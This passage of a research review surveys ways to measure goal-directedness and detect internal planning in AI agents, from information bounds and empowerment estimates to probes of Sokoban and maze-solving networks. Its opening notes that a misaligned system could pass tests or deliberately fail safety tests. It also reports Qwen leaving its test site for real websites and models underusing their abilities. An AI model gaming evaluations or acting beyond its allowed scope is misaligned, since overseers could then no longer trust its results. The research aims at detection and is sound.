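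Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with the wrong goal could behave well in tests, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that helped it reach the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but still describe noticing otherwise undetected goals as a key aim of alignment research. Ranking bits and expected utility don't help much for finding such goals because, unlike entropy reduction and control information, they require a goal to start from.

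### What the bound implies about a trained policy

If a trained policy removes more entropy than any blind policy could, the Touchette–Lloyd bound shows that it uses information about its surroundings. An observer can infer this without knowing the policy's goal or anything about the network's weights.

However, the inference yields nothing in some common test environments. Suppose an agent starts on a random square of an empty 8 × 8 room and always walks to the same square near the middle. It removes all six bits of uncertainty about its position. A blind agent can also do this by going left seven times and then up seven times. Walking into a wall leaves it where it is, so it always ends in the top-left corner. If we treat a whole sequence of moves as one action, the blind maximum is therefore also six bits, and the excess reduction is zero. The bounds defined for a particular goal avoid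 this problem, but we have to specify the goal to use them.

Even a large excess reduction shows only that the policy uses information, not how it uses it. The earlier thermostat, which brings a room to 20 °C from any of 16 temperatures, could be built in two ways. One version contains a table that lists the right setting for each temperature. The other contains a small model of the room, tries every setting in the model, and picks the one that leads to 20 °C. Both remove four bits of entropy and use four bits of information. Every quantity in the bound depends only on the starting distribution, the policy and the dynamics, which are the same for both versions, so no calculation from them can distinguish the table from the planner.

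Changing the room might distinguish the planner from the table. In a larger room, where each setting changes the temperature half as much, the table gives the wrong settings. The planner gives the right ones if it can update its model, but otherwise it makes the same mistakes as the table. A bigger table with entries for both rooms could also give the right settings.

The number of possible puzzles is a better argument against a lookup table. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. An 8 × 8 board allows about 24 trillion placements of the player, four boxes and four targets, even before counting different wall layouts. A network that solves new boards can't have memorized them all, but it might still rely on rules of thumb, such as pushing each box towards the nearest target, instead of searching.

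### Measuring information in a network

For a network that always makes the same move in the same state, I(X;C) is the entropy of its moves. With four possible moves, that is at most two bits per move, however long the network calculates. A network that chose each move by dividing the number of wall squares by four and using the remainder could also reach two bits.

Measuring the information between a network's input and the activity of one of its layers instead fails in many deterministic networks, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. If the units respond smoothly and never level off completely, different inputs produce different activity, so the information is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones, whether or not the network uses it.

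Earlier studies got finite, changing values by sorting each unit's activity into bins, but *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that the result depends on the size of the bins. Even with fixed bins, the result can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a unit's activity equals its input, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Bins of width 0.1 give 3.3 bits. If we multiply the activity by ten and divide the unit's outgoing weights by ten, the network behaves exactly as before, but the same bins now give 6.6 bits.

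Another option is to add noise to every unit. According to *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), the information becomes meaningful only when something in the network discards information, as noise does. With noise added, there is no formula for the information, so researchers have to estimate it from samples. The result also depends on how much noise they add, and it describes the noisy network rather than the original one.

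McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that N samples aren't enough to certify a large amount of information without assumptions about the distribution. They start with the problem of guaranteeing a lower bound on the KL divergence of P from Q when we know P exactly but can only draw samples from Q.

1. Mix a little of P into Q, so that on average one sample in N comes from P. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most log₂ N bits, because the mixture gives every state at least 1/N of its probability under P.
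2. With a probability of at least one in four, none of N samples from the mixture comes from P. The samples then look exactly like samples from Q.
3. A method that rarely promises too much for the mixture therefore can't usually promise more than log₂ N bits for Q.

For mutual information, N samples can certify at most 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. This limit comes from a similar argument about entropy. If N samples are all different, they could come from about N² equally likely states or from vastly more. A million samples can certify at most 47 bits, and certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

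McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that avoids this limit by giving up the guarantee. It fits one model to X alone and another to X given C, then subtracts the second model's average description length from the first's. Each length is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference can be too high or too low. In tests on artificial data, the estimator did better than the existing methods based on lower bounds.

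An experimenter who controls the starting state and knows the dynamics can do much better, and the Touchette–Lloyd bound could be useful in this case. Suppose a controller reads 1,000 random bits and flips every 1, and all 1,000 test runs end in a string of zeros. We can be 99% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.46% of runs, so the final string has at most about 4.6 bits of entropy and the controller has removed at least 995 bits. Flips only rearrange the strings, so the blind maximum is zero, and the controller must be using at least 995 bits of information. Without knowing the starting distribution and the dynamics, we could certify at most 27 bits from the same number of samples.

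No published study seems to have used the bound, or entropy reduction itself, to find an optimizer inside a trained network. The work on surprise-minimizing agents trained networks to lower entropy but did not look for optimizers inside them. One obstacle is that the blind maximum is hard to calculate for a realistic environment and can equal the whole reduction, as in the empty room. Researchers have looked for optimizers by measuring other things.

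### Empowerment of language-model agents

*Empowerment* is the information that an agent's actions carry about later states. In its original form, it is the largest amount that any way of choosing actions could achieve. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure what an agent achieves with the actions it actually takes:

effective empowerment = I(C;X'|X)

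This is the number of bits that the action reveals about a later state to someone who already knows the present state. The later state comes a random number of steps after the action, and the result is an average over the states the agent visits.

Control information measures how much a system's action depends on the state, and empowerment measures how much a later state depends on the action. The two can rank systems in opposite orders. The thermostat uses four bits of control information, but its effective empowerment is zero because anyone who knows the temperature knows what it will do. Someone who wanders at random through an open room uses no information about their position, but their empowerment one step ahead is two bits because their next position shows which of four directions they took. Their empowerment is lower over more steps because later random steps obscure the effect of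 the first.

Song and colleagues gave their agents a different goal in each run and left the goal out of the calculation, so the same state could lead to different actions. They hypothesized that an agent with more empowerment would do better on average over many goals. Earlier theoretical work supports this if rewards are spread evenly over the states.

For agents that read and write text, counting how often each state occurs doesn't work well, because the same state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues instead trained a network to identify which observation in a set actually came next, when the others came from different runs. They did this once with the agent's action given to the network and once without it, and used the difference as their estimate. Each half of the calculation gives a lower bound on an amount of information, but the difference between the two bounds can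 be too high or too low, and can even be negative.

Song and colleagues checked the method on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Both are small enough that the true values can be calculated. The estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means a perfect match. When they reworded the descriptions of the grid, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

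When agents did not reason in writing before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid with movable boxes and from 0.29 bits to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. These amounts are so small that the limit on certifying large amounts of information hardly matters.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, Song and colleagues compared four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Empowerment rose with performance in three of the four groups of tasks. It didn't in the shopping tasks, where Song and colleagues suspect that reasoning about prices, rather than navigating the site, limited performance. Qwen did badly on the Reddit tasks but still had high empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for outside websites such as the real Reddit. Empowerment counted its influence over which pages it reached, even though they were the wrong ones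 for the task.

A customer-service test showed another way the measure can go wrong. In airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen had more empowerment and performed better. In retail tasks, where all versions passed only 3–7% of the time, the smallest version had the most empowerment because it invented many kinds of invalid commands, which produced many kinds of error message.

Empowerment was more useful for finding important moments. In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, although the estimator had no information about what a login was for. A developer could use such a score to flag moments when an agent gains access to something, without listing those moments in advance.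 But the score depends only on the agent's behaviour and its environment, so it can't distinguish a planner from a lookup table either.

### Scoring behaviour against a goal

*Maximum-entropy goal-directedness* is the measure that gave 0.28 bits to a mouse that usually moved towards its cheese. MacDermott and colleagues also defined a version for an unknown goal, which searches a large family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

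They tested both versions in a 4 × 10 grid, where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. In one experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy at each size. With the true reward as the known goal, the score fell from 55 bits to 27, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. With the goal unknown, the score stayed between 46 and 51 bits, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal than the true one predicted its path better.

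The search for a goal can also miss the best candidate, so the method gives only a lower bound. When there was only one goal square, the search found a score of 49 bits, but considering the true reward would have given at least 55.

They prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An agent with plans for next week must therefore show some goal-directedness towards the state of the world tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead when searching for goals.

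The observer still has to choose which outcomes to examine. Any system that always acts the same way in the same state gets the highest possible score if the "outcome" is its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system is optimizing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that studying a network's internals might solve both problems, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

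Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different weakness. A model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Their score separates the two:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

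Everitt and colleagues tested each model on parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. The blocks in their simulation were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. They first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size but always used the blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and carrying out a building plan despite random disruptions.

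Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 didn't make full use of their abilities. All eight are now well behind the best models. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell far short of what it could do.

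The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures a lasting trait. However, it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught the models to finish quickly, and a model that pursues that goal well would get a low score for block-building. The score therefore can't reveal a goal nobody has thought of, and like the others in this section, it depends only on behaviour.

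### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence of learned search comes from networks that play Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and mistakes can be permanent.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned a game from 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. Networks of this type solve more boards when they have time to compute before moving. This suggests planning, but Bush and colleagues didn't accept it as proof, because learned rules of thumb might have the same effect. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them, and acts on them.

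To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict two things from the network's activity at each square: whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did much better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the player's future route.

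The predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a path that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also altered the network's plans. They built boards with a short route and a long one. Then they took the patterns that their probes associated with avoiding the short route and starting the long one, and added them to the network's activity. The table gives the percentage of boards that the network then solved by the long route.

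| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

A lookup table has no plan to alter in this way, so the experiment can distinguish it from a system that plans, which no score based on behaviour could do.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board, and 59 of them store planned paths. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased the information these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of boards the network solved fell by 57.6 percentage points.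 Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3.

The weights between the channels extend a path one square at a time, with a bias toward continuing straight. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can develop. Knowing this, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable and enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

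These results show that ordinary training can produce a network with an internal search procedure. But both teams already knew Sokoban's rules and goal, and they looked for plans about moving boxes. Detecting search toward an unknown goal would be harder, because nobody would know what to train the probes to predict.

### A language model's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigated mazes presented as text. A probe with one hidden layer correctly identified about 70% of the squares from the model's activity before the model began to reason. The decoded map usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

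This decoded map helps to distinguish mistakes about the maze from a failure to pursue the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. A test based only on behaviour would count all these moves against the model.

Probes also found traces of plans. They correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 42% before and 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best probe correctly predicted the next five moves only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

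The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than for the Sokoban players. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probes had found the map. They call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the decoded maps and plans cause the model's behaviour.

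Arghal and colleagues also found signs of a goal that wasn't in the prompt. In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. They detected this attraction from behaviour alone, but only because they had guessed that a key might distract the model and had built mazes to test it.
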